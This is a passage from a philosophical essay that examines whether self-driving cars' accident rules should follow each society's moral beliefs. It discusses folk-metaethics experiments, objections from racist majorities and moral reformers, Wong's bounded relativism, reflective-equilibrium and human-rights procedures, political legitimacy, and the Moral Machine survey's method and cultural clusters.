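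To test this, they gave 223 students at Baruch College in New York descriptions of two acts. In one, Horace kills his youngest child because he finds the child extremely unattractive. In the other, Dylan stabs a random passerby to test a new knife. A classmate thinks the act is wrong, and a second judge thinks it is permissible. Some students read that the second judge was Sam, an ordinary student at their college. Others read about a Mamilon, a member of an invented warrior tribe in the Amazon, or a Pentar, an extraterrestrial whose main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe. The students rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that at least one of the two judges must be wrong. The average rating was 5.4 for Sam, 4.4 for the Mamilon and 3.2 for the Pentar.

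Five more studies tested other explanations. Students in Singapore showed a similar pattern, so the result was not peculiar to Americans. Students who saw all three judges side by side still gave different answers for each, which suggests they did not regard the difference as a bias to correct. Their answers depended little on whether the person who did the killing or stabbing was American or Algerian, but a great deal on who was judging, as an appraiser relativist would expect. The students were not relativists about everything. When a Mamilon thought that Napoleon flew into battle in a helicopter, or that pasta grows on trees, they mostly said that somebody had to be wrong.

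In the last study, students judged separately whether one judge's belief must be incorrect and whether one judge must lack a good reason for their belief. On moral questions, they tended to deny that either belief had to be incorrect (average 2.9), but leaned slightly towards saying that one judge lacked a good reason (average 4.4). So they were not just excusing the Mamilon because of a different upbringing.

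Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, suggested another explanation. Participants may have assumed that the two judges had different acts in mind. The Mamilon, for example, might have thought the stabbing was a ritual the victim had agreed to. The researchers repeated the experiment with 615 American adults and found the same decline. But participants were also less likely to assume that the Mamilon or the Pentar understood that the victim did not want to be harmed.

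The descriptions in their next study specified that the child was healthy and the stabbed person was innocent and unwilling. Participants now chose among three answers: only the judge who condemned the act was correct, both judges were correct, or there was no truth of the matter.

| | Second judge is an American student | Second judge is from the Amazon tribe | Second judge is an extraterrestrial |
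|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkissian and colleagues: agreement that at least one judge must be wrong (1–7) | 5.4 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Sousa and colleagues, repeat: agreement that at least one judge must be wrong (1–7) | 5.8 | 4.9 | 4.3 |
| Sousa and colleagues, repeat: assumption that the second judge understood the victim's aversion to harm (1–7) | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Sousa and colleagues, clearer descriptions: only the condemning judge is correct | 82% | 74% | 53% |

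The difference between 82% and 74% was not statistically significant. The lower figure for the extraterrestrial seems to come from doubts about whether it understood pain. In a further study, 48% said only the condemning judge was correct when the extraterrestrial did not understand that people dislike being stabbed, compared with at least 70% when it did. Sousa and colleagues changed several features of the experiment at once, so they cannot say which change mattered most. Still, the large majority for universalism in the Amazon case is hard to reconcile with the idea that people become relativists as soon as they think about a distant culture.

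People's answers also depended on whether they saw an injustice. When a tribesman killed a healthy child for being ugly, as his tribe allowed, 92% agreed that this was wrong regardless of the prevailing cultural norms. When he killed a suffering child who had a deadly, contagious disease, only 37% agreed.

Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, found nearly the opposite using a longer survey that first taught people the difference between moral and metaethical questions. They surveyed 172 Americans and discarded 55, mainly for inattention or poor comprehension. Among the remaining 117, 77% of answers about morality in general and 89% of answers about particular issues were anti-realist, meaning that they denied moral truths independent of what people think. These figures could have been inflated because four of the answer options were typically anti-realist and only two were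 realist, but in a separate study the same kind of question produced mostly realist answers about science.

The view behind Pölzler's car is only one form of anti-realism, however. Participants chose the view that moral truth depends on what most people in a culture believe in 36% of the general answers and 24% of the particular ones. They chose the view that it depends on each individual's beliefs in 25% and 42%. Only 7 of the 117 participants chose the cultural view in all four of the general tasks that offered it. If lay opinion decides the matter, the case for letting owners choose their own settings is at least as good as the case for following the majority.

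Other papers suggest that people's views are mixed. Pölzler's *Revisiting Folk Moral Realism* (2016) reanalysed four of the early experiments, including Goodwin and Darley's, and concluded that most people are realists about some moral issues and anti-realists about others. Moss et al. (2025) likewise summarise the research as suggesting that people regard some issues as objective and others as relative, and disagree about which are which. *Exploring Metaethical Commitments* found only weak associations between different metaethical beliefs, and warned that philosophers' categories may be a poor guide to how lay people think.

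Some experiments suggest that local approval affects how bad people judge an act to be, but does not alone determine whether they find it acceptable. *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm* (2022) reports that people in both Seoul and Los Angeles judged wrongs less severely when these were distant in space or time or when authorities had consented to them. ProSocial World's *Are large scale societies outliers when it comes to core elements* describes research in other societies, where participants judged harms such as theft and poisoning a well to be less bad if a local authority figure approved, but still unacceptable. This is only indirect evidence against relativism, because a leader's approval is not the same as a majority's belief.

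None of these experiments asked about unavoidable car accidents. The boy/adult case differs from the cases they used because nobody in it acts out of cruelty and someone will die whatever the car does. People might well be relativists about that choice but universalists about a car that targets members of a minority.

### Faster acceptance and "moral colonialism"

The practical arguments for following each society's moral beliefs do not depend on relativism being true. People will probably be more willing to buy self-driving cars, and to support laws that favour them, if the cars do what they think is right. A car that follows each society's beliefs matches the majority's beliefs everywhere, while a car that follows one universal standard will conflict with prevailing beliefs in at least some countries. The sooner societies adopt self-driving cars, the greater the benefits. Pölzler notes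 that human error causes the overwhelming majority of road accidents, and that self-driving cars could prevent tens of thousands of deaths a year. They would also help people who cannot drive, and reduce congestion and emissions.

This argument assumes that moral beliefs predict what people will accept on the road, but there is evidence against this. As Hübner and White noted, people can praise cars that sacrifice their passengers and still not want to buy one. A relativist car may therefore sell badly in a society that believes in sacrificing passengers. Pölzler expects the link between belief and acceptance to be even stronger when people's own safety is at stake, since people want to be saved. But their moral beliefs and their preferences as customers are most likely to conflict in those cases.

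Asking people about crashes could also do harm. Furey and Hill (2020) argue in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars* that the best-known survey on the subject is an obstacle to public acceptance of the cars. If they are right, a relativist programme would be awkward to run, because it would have to repeat such surveys.

Even if the argument succeeds, universalists can use it too. A utilitarian might install whichever rule is most popular locally because that gets safer cars onto the road sooner. Suppose a popular rule causes 10 more deaths a year than the best rule, but brings forward the switch to self-driving cars, which saves 1,000 lives a year. The utilitarian would choose the popular rule and still think it morally worse.

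Pölzler's second practical argument is that universalist accident rules would let a small part of humanity impose its moral views on everybody else, which Pölzler calls "moral colonialism". In 2021 Pölzler expected manufacturers in the United States, Germany and Japan to set most of the rules. Azim Shariff, one of the lead researchers on the Moral Machine, had already urged manufacturers to be "sensitive to the cultural differences" in the places where their cars would make ethical decisions. Chinese companies have since become major developers of self-driving cars as well, so the views imposed on a small country might now be Western or Chinese.

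Pölzler presents this mainly as a risk of bad consequences. People who feel that foreigners have imposed a rule on them may protest, turn against the manufacturers or refuse to use the cars, and so lose the benefits. That seems plausible, particularly in countries with a history of foreign rule. But Pölzler cites no evidence of how many people would care about an accident rule they will probably never see applied.

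Colonialism is also objectionable in itself, but a universalist can object to it too, on the grounds that every people has a right to govern its own roads. Relativism does not by itself require tolerance. A car that follows its society's moral beliefs also does not help people who disagree with the majority in their own country. It may matter little to a member of an ethnic minority whether a foreign company or her own neighbours decided that her life should count for less.

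### Getting an "ought" from a survey

Suppose a survey shows that most people in a country believe the car should kill the adult. Some philosophers argue that nothing follows from this about what the car should do. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, call this kind of inference a naturalistic fallacy, which means deriving a conclusion about what ought to be from premises that only describe what is. Their simplest example is concluding that "dishonesty is ethical" from the premise that "few people are honest".

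They apply the point to researchers who used Moral Machine answers to estimate how much value people in different regions place on saving, for instance, a young person over an old one. They see nothing wrong with this as a description of cultural preferences, but they object to building a car on it and calling the car moral. If people in some region valued the members of an ethnic minority less, the car would reproduce their prejudice. Leaving race out of the scenarios, as the designers did, may prevent this, but it is an ethical decision that they did not get from the population, and it also makes the results a less accurate picture of what people there value.

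A relativist can avoid the fallacy by adding a premise:

1. Most people in this society believe that it is right for the car to kill the adult.
2. An action is right in a society if and only if most people there believe that it is right.
3. Therefore, in this society, it is right for the car to kill the adult.

This argument is valid. Utilitarians need a premise like the second one, because facts about happiness don't imply anything about what to do unless we also accept that right actions maximise happiness. So the gap between "is" and "ought" is no more of a problem for relativists than for utilitarians.

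Kim and colleagues consider a similar reply, based on the premise that machines ought to reflect observed human preferences and values. They reject the premise because most people cheat a little and because whole societies have condoned slavery and racism. Most people who cheat probably believe that cheating is wrong, and Pölzler's car follows people's beliefs rather than their behaviour, so the cheating example does not count against the relativist's premise. The slavery example does, since many people in slaveholding societies believed that slavery was right.

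The philosopher John Harris, who imagined the organ lottery, attacks the Moral Machine project along similar lines. In *The Immoral Machine* (2019), he attributes a four-step argument to the researchers, and he thinks it fails at every step. First, they find out what the public wants to happen. Second, they claim popular acceptance for these preferences, and persuade buyers and manufacturers that the cars have the best solutions. Third, they presume that citizens' agreement gives a moral licence to act on the preferences. Fourth, they infer that it is permissible to program a car to spare or condemn people outside the car.

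The third step is the most important. Agreement sometimes makes an act permissible, as when a patient consents to an operation, but the patient is accepting a risk to herself. When a young majority tells a survey that cars should hit the old, most of them are accepting a risk to somebody else. A relativist would answer that consent is irrelevant, because what the majority believes is what is right in that society. This answer relies entirely on the second premise, so the is-ought objection depends on whether that premise is acceptable.

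### If the majority favours white people

Pölzler tests the premise by imagining a society in which most people believe that cars should always favour white people over people of colour. On the relativist view, cars there morally ought to do so, and a programmer who left race out of the rule would act wrongly. Many people will consider this enough to refute relativism.

A relativist's most natural reply is that nobody outside the society has to approve of the rule. Under ordinary appraiser relativism, an Austrian who says that the racist rule is wrong says something true relative to Austrian standards. But Pölzler's version does not allow this reply, because it counts only the standards of the society where the car is driving, so her claim would not be true.

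Pölzler also distinguishes the moral objection from a worry about practical consequences, and thinks the practical worry is minor. The rule would be popular where it applied, so it would not delay the introduction of the cars. Few societies are likely to want strongly racist or sexist rules, and state or human rights law would block some of them. As evidence, Pölzler notes that Moral Machine respondents in all three clusters favoured women over men on average.

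These points do not make the rule any less wrong in a society that wants it. "Popular" here means popular with the majority, and the people the cars would hit may feel differently. The example of women and men is also less reassuring than Pölzler suggests. It shows that these respondents were not prejudiced against women, but also that they were willing to let a person's sex decide who dies, so a relativist car that followed their answers would sometimes kill a man because he was a man.

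Another reply is that racist beliefs usually depend on factual errors, for example about intelligence or criminality, and that a car should follow only the beliefs people would keep if they knew the facts. This would deal with many real cases. But someone could be well informed and still care more about people who look like him. Correcting people's factual errors might also change the majority's other moral beliefs, in which case the car could follow beliefs that hardly anybody in the society currently holds.

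The evidence about ordinary people's metaethical views gives relativism only limited support here. Sousa and colleagues' participants mostly regarded clear injustices as wrong whatever a culture thinks of them, so anyone who treats lay intuitions as evidence for relativism should count this as evidence against relativism about racist rules. Pölzler and Wright's participants were more relativist, but only 41% of their answers about a statement on refusing to hire a qualified person because of race fitted cultural relativism.

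Pölzler thinks the most plausible reply is to adopt a limited relativism like Wong's, which holds that human nature rules out some moralities whatever people believe. Adopting it means giving up the second premise as stated.

### Mistaken societies and reformers

Suppose 60% of people in a country believe that cars should put cyclists last, and a reformer campaigns to persuade them that cyclists' lives matter as much as anyone else's. On Pölzler's definition, she is wrong. She even contradicts herself if she says "most of us are mistaken about this", because the majority's belief makes a moral claim true. Five years later, she has persuaded enough people that 60% agree with her, so she is now right and the cars' rule changes to match. But under relativism, the new rule doesn't correct a mistake in the old one, because each was right when most people believed it.

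It is also unclear how a convinced relativist should answer a survey about accident rules. If the right answer is whatever most people believe, she should find out what others think before she forms a view. But if everyone did this, there would be no views to find out. In practice, people avoid this problem by thinking about the risks to cyclists, and they treat the question as having an answer that doesn't depend on the survey. A relativist can reply that her theory is meant to explain what makes moral beliefs true, not to advise people on how to form them. The theories of Prinz and Harman avoid the problem more easily because they base moral truth on sentiments or agreements, which people can have before they have any opinion about what is right.

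The relativist's best reply about the reformer is that societies hold many moral beliefs, which can conflict. Most people in the reformer's country might also believe that every innocent person's life counts equally. She can then argue that the rule about cyclists violates a principle her fellow citizens already accept. If they wrongly think cyclists cause most accidents, she can also correct that belief. Many real reformers have argued in these ways. But the relativist must then explain why the general principle should prevail over the particular belief when a majority holds both. Pölzler leaves open how to derive judgements about particular accidents from general principles.

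Moral progress raises a related problem. *Vindicating Moral Progress* (Blog of the APA, 2021) observes that if right and wrong depend on the individual, hardly any claim about progress will be true for more than a small number of people. Relativism about societies is less extreme, because everyone in the reformer's country can truly say, by their current standards, that the treatment of cyclists has improved. But five years earlier, people there could have said just as truly, by the standards they held then, that the change would make things worse. If the campaign had instead persuaded the country to put children last as well, people would have called that progress too.

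Many people may not find this as troubling as philosophers do. In *Moral progress, knowledge and error*, Pölzler, Zijlstra and Dijkstra (2022) surveyed people about whether objective moral progress, knowledge and error are possible. Belief in them was not dominant, and respondents considered them less objective than scientific progress, knowledge and error. But someone who doubts that there is objective moral error can still think that her own country is wrong about cyclists. Pölzler's definition rules out that thought too, if she knows that most of her compatriots disagree with her.

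The hardest case is a society whose beliefs are consistent and well informed. Its members know how dangerous cycling is and who causes accidents, but they think cyclists' lives count for less, and their other beliefs fit with this. A reformer who disagrees cannot appeal to a shared principle or correct a factual error. A universalist can say that the reformer may still be right, but on Pölzler's version of relativism, the reformer is wrong until a majority agrees with her.

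## Positions between the two

In David Wong's version of relativism, a society's moral beliefs help determine what is right there, but only within limits that apply to every society. This would allow the reformer to be right before a majority agreed with her, even in a country whose beliefs are consistent and well informed. Other writers have looked for a middle position by checking public opinion against moral theory, or by asking who has the authority to choose an accident rule.

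### Relativism within universal limits

Wong (2023), in *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, argues that there is a "bounded plurality" of true or most justified moralities. Several moralities qualify, but not every morality that a society accepts. Wong grew up Chinese American in the Midwest, and half of him agreed with his mother, who thought that fulfilling one's responsibilities mattered most and could not understand the American obsession with happiness.

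In an interview with Marshall in *The Pluralist*, Wong derives the limits from morality's purposes, which are to help people cooperate without relying on force and to help each person put their own conflicting motives into some order. Like Leben, he compares morality to a bridge, but he concludes that more than one design may work, even at the same point on the same river. The bridge's purpose and the available materials still rule out many designs.

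Wong thinks every adequate morality must meet at least three requirements. It must require people to return good for good, because they are partly self-interested and cooperation would otherwise be too demanding. It must be justifiable to the people it governs, so it cannot subordinate anyone's interests on the basis of falsehoods, such as the claim that a race is naturally inferior. It must also value what Wong calls accommodation, a willingness to stay on constructive terms with people despite serious disagreement.

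According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Wong's earlier book, *Natural Moralities*, the norms that a group accepts determine whether its members' moral statements are true, provided that the norms meet these universal requirements.

Wong developed the requirements for whole moralities, so applying them to accident rules takes some guesswork. Suppose most people in a society want cars to favour white people. If they want this because they think other races are naturally inferior, the second requirement excludes the rule. If their preference does not depend on a falsehood, reciprocity is a better objection. Members of the minority obey the traffic laws that keep everyone else safe but get less protection in return. But Wong's reciprocity norm may only require some fitting return, and a rule that gave the minority slightly less weight would still give them something. It is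 unclear how much inequality his limits allow.

The reformer can raise the same objection. Cyclists follow rules that protect other people, and a car programmed to always put them last gives them little in return. If this breaches reciprocity, she is right about the cyclists even though 60% of her country still disagrees with her.

Wong's limits allow many other rules. Wong thinks that the most profound moral disagreements are often between people who share the same values but rank them differently, and that some would remain even if people corrected their factual errors and biases. So Russia and China could weigh youth differently without either being wrong. The limits would probably also allow a society to adopt any of the four universalist rules for the six-person case, since none of them depends on a falsehood or denies protection to a group that cooperates.

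Wong's argument for this view begins with what he calls moral ambivalence, the experience of disagreeing with someone, seeing that their position is reasonable, and becoming less confident that one's own is uniquely right. He thinks the existence of several true moralities explains this experience better than universalism does. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that many people have the experience, and suggests that it is more likely to result from accepting relativism than to support it. The reviewer finds a stronger argument in the claim that human nature limits what a workable morality can contain without determining all of it.

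A universalist could accept that claim too. The one true morality might forbid some accident rules, permit several others and leave the choice among those to each society. Wong replies that local priorities partly determine what is morally true for the people who hold them, rather than only selecting among permitted options. The philosophical difference is real, but a carmaker would find it hard to detect because both views forbid some rules and allow different countries to use different ones.

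The limits are also open to dispute. The review points out that Mahayana Buddhists believe everyone can overcome self-interest completely. If they are right, a morality without reciprocity may be possible. A society that took this ideal seriously might want every car to endanger its own passengers before any stranger.

Disagreement within a society is a bigger problem for anyone writing an accident rule. The review gives the example of a few Confucian families living in the individualistic United States. Wong would not call their values mistaken, because they also belong to the Confucian tradition. But he does not explain what is true for people who belong to groups with conflicting moralities. In the interview, he denies that people are subject to a group's morality because they belong to the group. That makes it easier to respect dissenters but harder to program a car. If a Confucian grandfather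 and an individualistic teenager step into the road together, the car cannot apply a different morality to each. Accommodation would be a reason to look for a rule both could live with, but it does not determine which rule that is.

### Checking public opinion against moral theory

Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, propose a procedure for choosing a policy. They think governments should neither adopt public preferences as they stand nor ignore them. Their method adapts Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts their judgements about particular cases and their general principles until the two fit together. In the collective version, the judgements come from the public, and a group of policymakers, experts and citizens compares them with competing moral theories without trying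 to establish which theory is correct.

The procedure has three main steps:

1. Collect people's preferences and screen them. Discard answers that depend on the wording or order of the questions or on a passing mood. Check that respondents understood the issue, had time to think, and represent the whole population.
2. Compare the remaining preferences with the theories that moral philosophers take seriously, and with relevant principles and guidelines.
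3. Favour policies that fit both public preferences and several theories. Reject preferences that all or most reasonable theories reject, however popular they are.

Screening can include comparing what people say with what they do. Savulescu and colleagues cite surveys in which fewer than 45% of pregnant women said they would end the pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but over 90% of women who receive the diagnosis do. They think survey answers that clearly conflict with behaviour are a poor basis for policy.

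The method gives a clear answer for some features of accident rules. Moral Machine respondents tended to favour women over men, but Kantian, utilitarian and contractualist theories all give reasons to ignore sex, so the car should ignore it. Respondents also preferred to save more people rather than fewer. Utilitarians and contractualists agree with them, and Savulescu and colleagues think there is a strong case for letting this preference shape policy, although a strict egalitarian might toss a coin to decide whether to save one person or five.

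Age is a harder case. Savulescu and colleagues think that the preference for sparing the young survives the first step. The Moral Machine's respondents were disproportionately young men, but none of the six demographic factors examined, including age and sex, reversed the preference. People who saw only written descriptions of the crashes answered much like those who saw only pictures. Doctors also sometimes consider age when allocating organs for transplant, which suggests that the preference is not confined to surveys. However, these checks do not address how the crash scenarios themselves may have distorted the results by giving respondents no way to say that age should not count. Surveys that include this option find much less support for favouring the young.

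At the second step, the theories disagree:

- On the Kantian view, people's equal dignity forbids the car to distinguish between them by age.
- Utilitarians would generally spare the younger person, who has more future well-being to lose.
- Contractualists who use Rawls's veil of ignorance would probably spare the younger person, Savulescu and colleagues think, but perhaps only if the difference in age were large.

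Their evidence for the last point is a study in which participants decided which of two infants to save. Participants favoured the infant who would live much longer, but tended to prefer a coin toss when the difference in life expectancy was small, such as 40 years against 41. Savulescu and colleagues suggest that we might therefore spare a 10-year-old over an 80-year-old, but toss a coin between a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old.

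The study gives only weak support for this. Ten years is a much larger difference than one, and both infants had only just begun their lives, while a 20-year-old has already lived ten years longer than a 10-year-old. Using the study this way also weakens the second step, because contractualism was supposed to test public preferences, but its conclusion about age now comes partly from another survey of preferences.

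On Savulescu and colleagues' reading, public opinion and two theories favour taking large age differences into account, and one theory forbids it. They admit they have no "ready recipe" for a widespread preference that some theories support and others reject. A policy based on such a preference may be legitimate, in their view, but will have only a qualified moral justification. They add that deliberators can give more weight to theories that better reflect the public's views. But this would count public opinion twice, as the preference being examined and in the weights of the theories used to examine it.

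The method is partly universalist, because a preference that all serious theories reject should not influence cars anywhere. Where the theories disagree, public opinion matters more, so a country in the Eastern cluster might reasonably give age less weight than one in the Western cluster. Savulescu and colleagues treat a widely shared intuition as evidence about what is right and as a reason to regard a policy as legitimate. Unlike relativists, they hold that the intuition can still be mistaken, because the majority's belief does not make the policy right.

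### Human rights as a tie-breaker

Paulo and Kirchmair (2025), in *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, add another step to the procedure, using human rights as a tie-breaker when public preferences and moral theories give no clear answer. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, a review article on their book, explains that human rights can play this role because they express an international agreement on fundamental values, reached through long and difficult social processes. Where the surveys cover only one region, Paulo and Kirchmair would use that region's human rights standards.

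Paulo and Kirchmair apply this method to age. Surveys conflict on whether people want cars to favour the young, and Kantians and utilitarians disagree about whether cars should. But the human right to equality includes an obligation not to discriminate, and most jurisdictions ban age discrimination. They therefore conclude that cars should ignore age. Savulescu and colleagues used much the same method but thought that large differences in age should probably count.

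Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz and wrote the article as a doctoral researcher, finds the tie-breaker compelling but incomplete. One criticism is that Paulo and Kirchmair do not specify how to weigh preferences against theories. Suppose 80% of the public and one theory support one rule, while 50% of the public and three theories support another. Their method provides no way to determine which rule has more support, or whether they are close enough to count as a tie. The same criticism applies to the original procedure. A regulator could fix the weights in advance, but choosing them would itself require a moral judgement.

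Hölzer also questions whether human rights add anything to the moral theories. Kantians already forbid discrimination by personal characteristics. If the right to equality has the same moral basis, using it to break the tie may count the Kantian argument twice.

The example of age raises a related difficulty. Countries that ban age discrimination still set a minimum driving age and reserve some pensions for older people, because they regard these distinctions as justified. Someone who wants the car to spare the boy will say that this distinction is justified too, because the boy has more life to lose. We cannot use the ban to refute this unless we have already decided that having more years left is a bad reason to spare him.

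Hölzer points out that human rights may rule out some policies without identifying a single correct one. Even if the car must ignore age, it still needs a policy for the case of the boy and the adult. Paulo and colleagues note that treating people equally could mean disregarding their personal characteristics or choosing between them at random. A car that disregards age might spare the adult because of the signal, or brake and stay in its lane, while a car that chooses at random would do neither consistently.

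A defender of the tie-breaker could answer the charge of repetition by giving human rights a political role. Most countries have ratified the main human rights treaties, so a government can appeal to them as commitments it has already made, even if the treaties contain no new moral argument. This defence depends on who has agreed to a rule rather than on how many theories support it.

### Authority without moral proof

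Himmelreich (2020) argues in *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy* that neither moral theories nor surveys can settle how self-driving cars should behave. People have to decide this together, so they also need to consider reasonable disagreement, individual freedom and legitimate authority.

Himmelreich's essay, which also appeared in Communications of the ACM, starts with left turns across oncoming traffic. Each turn carries a negligible risk, but a large fleet will make enough of them to injure a significant number of people. Driving round the block is safer but slower. A utilitarian might calculate the best balance between safety and speed, and a survey might show which balance people prefer. Himmelreich thinks that even if we knew the correct moral theory, we should hesitate to impose its answer, because people should have some freedom to act on their own beliefs and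 make mistakes.

It also matters who has the authority to set the rule. A carmaker that had discovered the morally best accident rule would still need to explain why it was entitled to impose that rule on a whole country, just as a private company might have no right to regulate meat-eating even if everyone agreed it was wrong. *According to Whose Morals?* similarly calls for a public, collective framework of principles to make the cars' decisions socially acceptable.

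This approach differs from relativism because a vote can authorise a rule without making it right. Suppose 60% of people in the reformer's country believe that cars should put cyclists last, and parliament makes this the law. Under Pölzler's relativism, the majority's belief makes the rule right and the reformer is mistaken. On the political view, the law may oblige carmakers to install the rule, but the reformer may still be correct that the rule is wrong.

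The two views also differ if parliament ignores the 60% and passes a law that protects cyclists. Pölzler's relativist must say that the cars now behave wrongly. Savulescu and colleagues note that a law can be legitimate without public support if the public took part in the process that produced it, for example by electing the legislators. If there is no law, the relativist can still infer the right rule from the majority's beliefs, but a defender of the political view would say that nobody yet has the authority to impose it.

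Himmelreich does not think majority opinion can settle how far a government may force people to comply. He suggests, among other things, letting passengers set some driving parameters themselves. That seems reasonable when a passenger accepts a longer journey to avoid a left turn. It is harder to defend when the setting shifts danger onto pedestrians, and selfish settings could leave everybody worse off.

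Voting also has practical limits. In *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu compare referendums with collective reflective equilibrium, using the example of whether people's responsibility for their own health should affect how healthcare is allocated. They find that referendums often produce coarse results that do not capture the reasons behind people's preferences. For example, if a referendum decided that cars should consider age, programmers still would not know whether to distinguish a 10-year-old from a 20-year-old.

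Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez, in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, separate politics from morality more sharply. A moral question is about what I should do, given that other people's interests matter for their own sake, while a political question is about what we should do, given our ends and means. They argue that regulating cars is a political question, so lawmakers should choose the rule that best serves the community's general ends. Lawmakers should take citizens' moral beliefs into account as social facts, without giving them the authority they have in relativism.

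For example, a community that wants to minimise road deaths might require cars to give priority to pedestrians in most situations, because pedestrians are more vulnerable. Some people walk far more than others, so the rule may benefit them more, although Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues deny that it favours one part of society over another, since anyone may walk one day and travel by car the next. Even with unequal benefits, the rule may still serve the community's aim of reducing deaths.

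This test differs from Himmelreich's because a rule could serve a community's ends well even if the people who made it had little respect for reasonable disagreement. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues also reject Himmelreich's description of the problem as one of social choice, because they think it would make lawmakers translate everyone's preferences into every piece of legislation. They would rather start from general ends such as safety and freedom. Communities rank these differently, as their gun laws show, so accident rules could differ too.

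Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues reject moral relativism, and they think the standard for good politics is the same everywhere, namely whether a policy serves the community's ends. The racist society is a problem for their view too, because if it ranks white dominance among its highest ends, a rule that favours white people may be good politics by this standard. They can still call the rule morally wrong, but they give lawmakers no way to choose between the two verdicts, since they hold that politics comes first from the political point of view and morality from the moral one.

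They claim that the political perspective usually ought to take precedence in regulating self-driving cars, but it is hard to see what kind of "ought" this is. A political "ought" would assume the priority it is supposed to establish, while a moral one would mean that moral considerations determine when politics should come first.

### Whether legitimacy avoids metaethics

The political approach makes it less urgent to settle the metaethical question of what makes moral judgements true, because members of a parliament can vote for the same accident rule for utilitarian, Kantian or relativist reasons. This is a considerable advantage for a regulator, who cannot wait for philosophers to agree about the six-person case.

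But the approach needs principles of its own. Himmelreich thinks that governments and companies should respect reasonable disagreement and individual freedom. These look like moral requirements, so universalists and relativists can disagree about whether they apply everywhere, just as they disagree about accident rules. Suppose most people in a country believe that only religious leaders should make the laws, and those leaders issue an accident rule by decree. The decree may be legitimate if the principles of legitimacy depend on local beliefs, but if they are universal, it may lack authority even though most people there accept the leaders' right to issue it.

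A position can avoid a universal claim by addressing only societies that already accept democratic principles. Brändle and Schmidt do something like this by basing regulation on commitments that reasonable citizens of a democratic society share. The restriction is coherent, but it offers no guidance to a company that wants to sell cars in a country ruled by decree.

Few people would accept that a democratic vote could authorise cars to favour white people. Someone who defends the legitimacy of rules chosen by vote can say that voting has authority only because it treats citizens as equals, so it cannot authorise a rule that denies their equality. This is a good reason to limit what majorities may do, but it relies on a moral belief in equality that some societies might reject.

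Still, a universal principle of legitimacy would be much less demanding than a universal accident rule. Someone can be sure that people deserve a say in rules that might kill them without knowing whether the car should spare the boy. She could be a universalist about who should decide and still expect cars to behave differently from country to country. But her principle might require more than national elections, since visitors like the Austrian cyclist cannot vote in them.

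## Whether societies disagree about accidents: the cross-national surveys

Pölzler's argument that relativists and universalists must disagree about accident rules works only if majorities in different societies want a car to do opposite things. Pölzler calls the evidence on this question "sparse and preliminary" and relies mainly on the Moral Machine.

### How the Moral Machine worked

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Its website opened in English in June 2016 and later added nine other languages. Visitors saw drawings of what would happen if a self-driving car with failed brakes stayed on course or swerved. Either way, between one and five characters would die. Visitors clicked on the outcome they thought the car should choose and could not give a neutral answer.

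The 20 possible characters included a boy, an elderly woman, a doctor, a homeless person and a dog. Each session had 13 dilemmas. Twelve tested species, number of characters, age, sex, fitness and social status, with two dilemmas for each. In a dilemma about age, for example, the site might put a boy and a woman on one side and a man and an elderly woman on the other. The thirteenth dilemma was completely random.

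The site also varied three features of the situation at random: which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing with or against the signal. With the six characteristics, these make nine factors and about 26 million possible dilemmas.

To estimate the effect of age, the researchers did in essence the following:

1. They treated each side of each dilemma as an observation, scored 1 if the visitor spared that group and 0 if not.
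2. They calculated how often visitors spared the younger groups and how often they spared the older ones, weighting the observations to correct for the site showing some arrangements of crossing signals more often than others.
3. They subtracted the second figure from the first.

The result is called the average marginal component effect. Because the site varied the other features at random, those features should not favour the young or the old on average.

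In these dilemmas, sparing the younger group always meant killing the older one. If visitors spared the younger group in a share p of decisions, they spared the older group in 1 − p, and the effect is the difference, 2p − 1. An effect of 0 means that visitors split evenly, and an effect of 1 means that they always spared the younger group. Awad and colleagues report an effect of 0.49 for age, so visitors spared the younger group about 75% of the time.

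The table below gives all nine effects as Paulo and colleagues list them, with the approximate share of decisions each implies.

| Preference | Effect | Share of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 79% |
| More characters over fewer | 0.51 | 76% |
| Younger over older | 0.49 | 75% |
| Crossing legally over crossing illegally | 0.35 | 68% |
| Higher over lower social status | 0.35 | 68% |
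| Fitter over less fit | 0.16 | 58% |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 56% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | 53% |

Awad and colleagues suggest that the three strongest preferences, for sparing humans, more lives and the young, could be building blocks for a universal machine ethics. They consider the last two preferences in the table too weak to matter much for policy.

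Many of the visitors came from the United States, Russia, Canada, Germany and France, so these averages give more weight to those countries' views and do not represent the world's population. The figure for social status comes from dilemmas that made visitors choose between executives and homeless people, so it does not measure views on social status in general.

### The three clusters

Awad and colleagues calculated the nine effects for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, then expressed each effect as a distance above or below the average across countries. A clustering program started with each country as its own group and repeatedly merged the two groups whose merger added least to the variation within groups. At the highest level, this produced three clusters.

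The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster contains East Asian countries such as China, Japan and Taiwan, and mainly Muslim countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin American countries, France, and several places with historical ties to France.

Preferences for sparing the young and people of high status were weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern cluster. Southern respondents also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets than the other two clusters did, and stronger preferences for sparing women and fit people. Preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers, and for sparing people crossing legally, were about equally strong in all three clusters.

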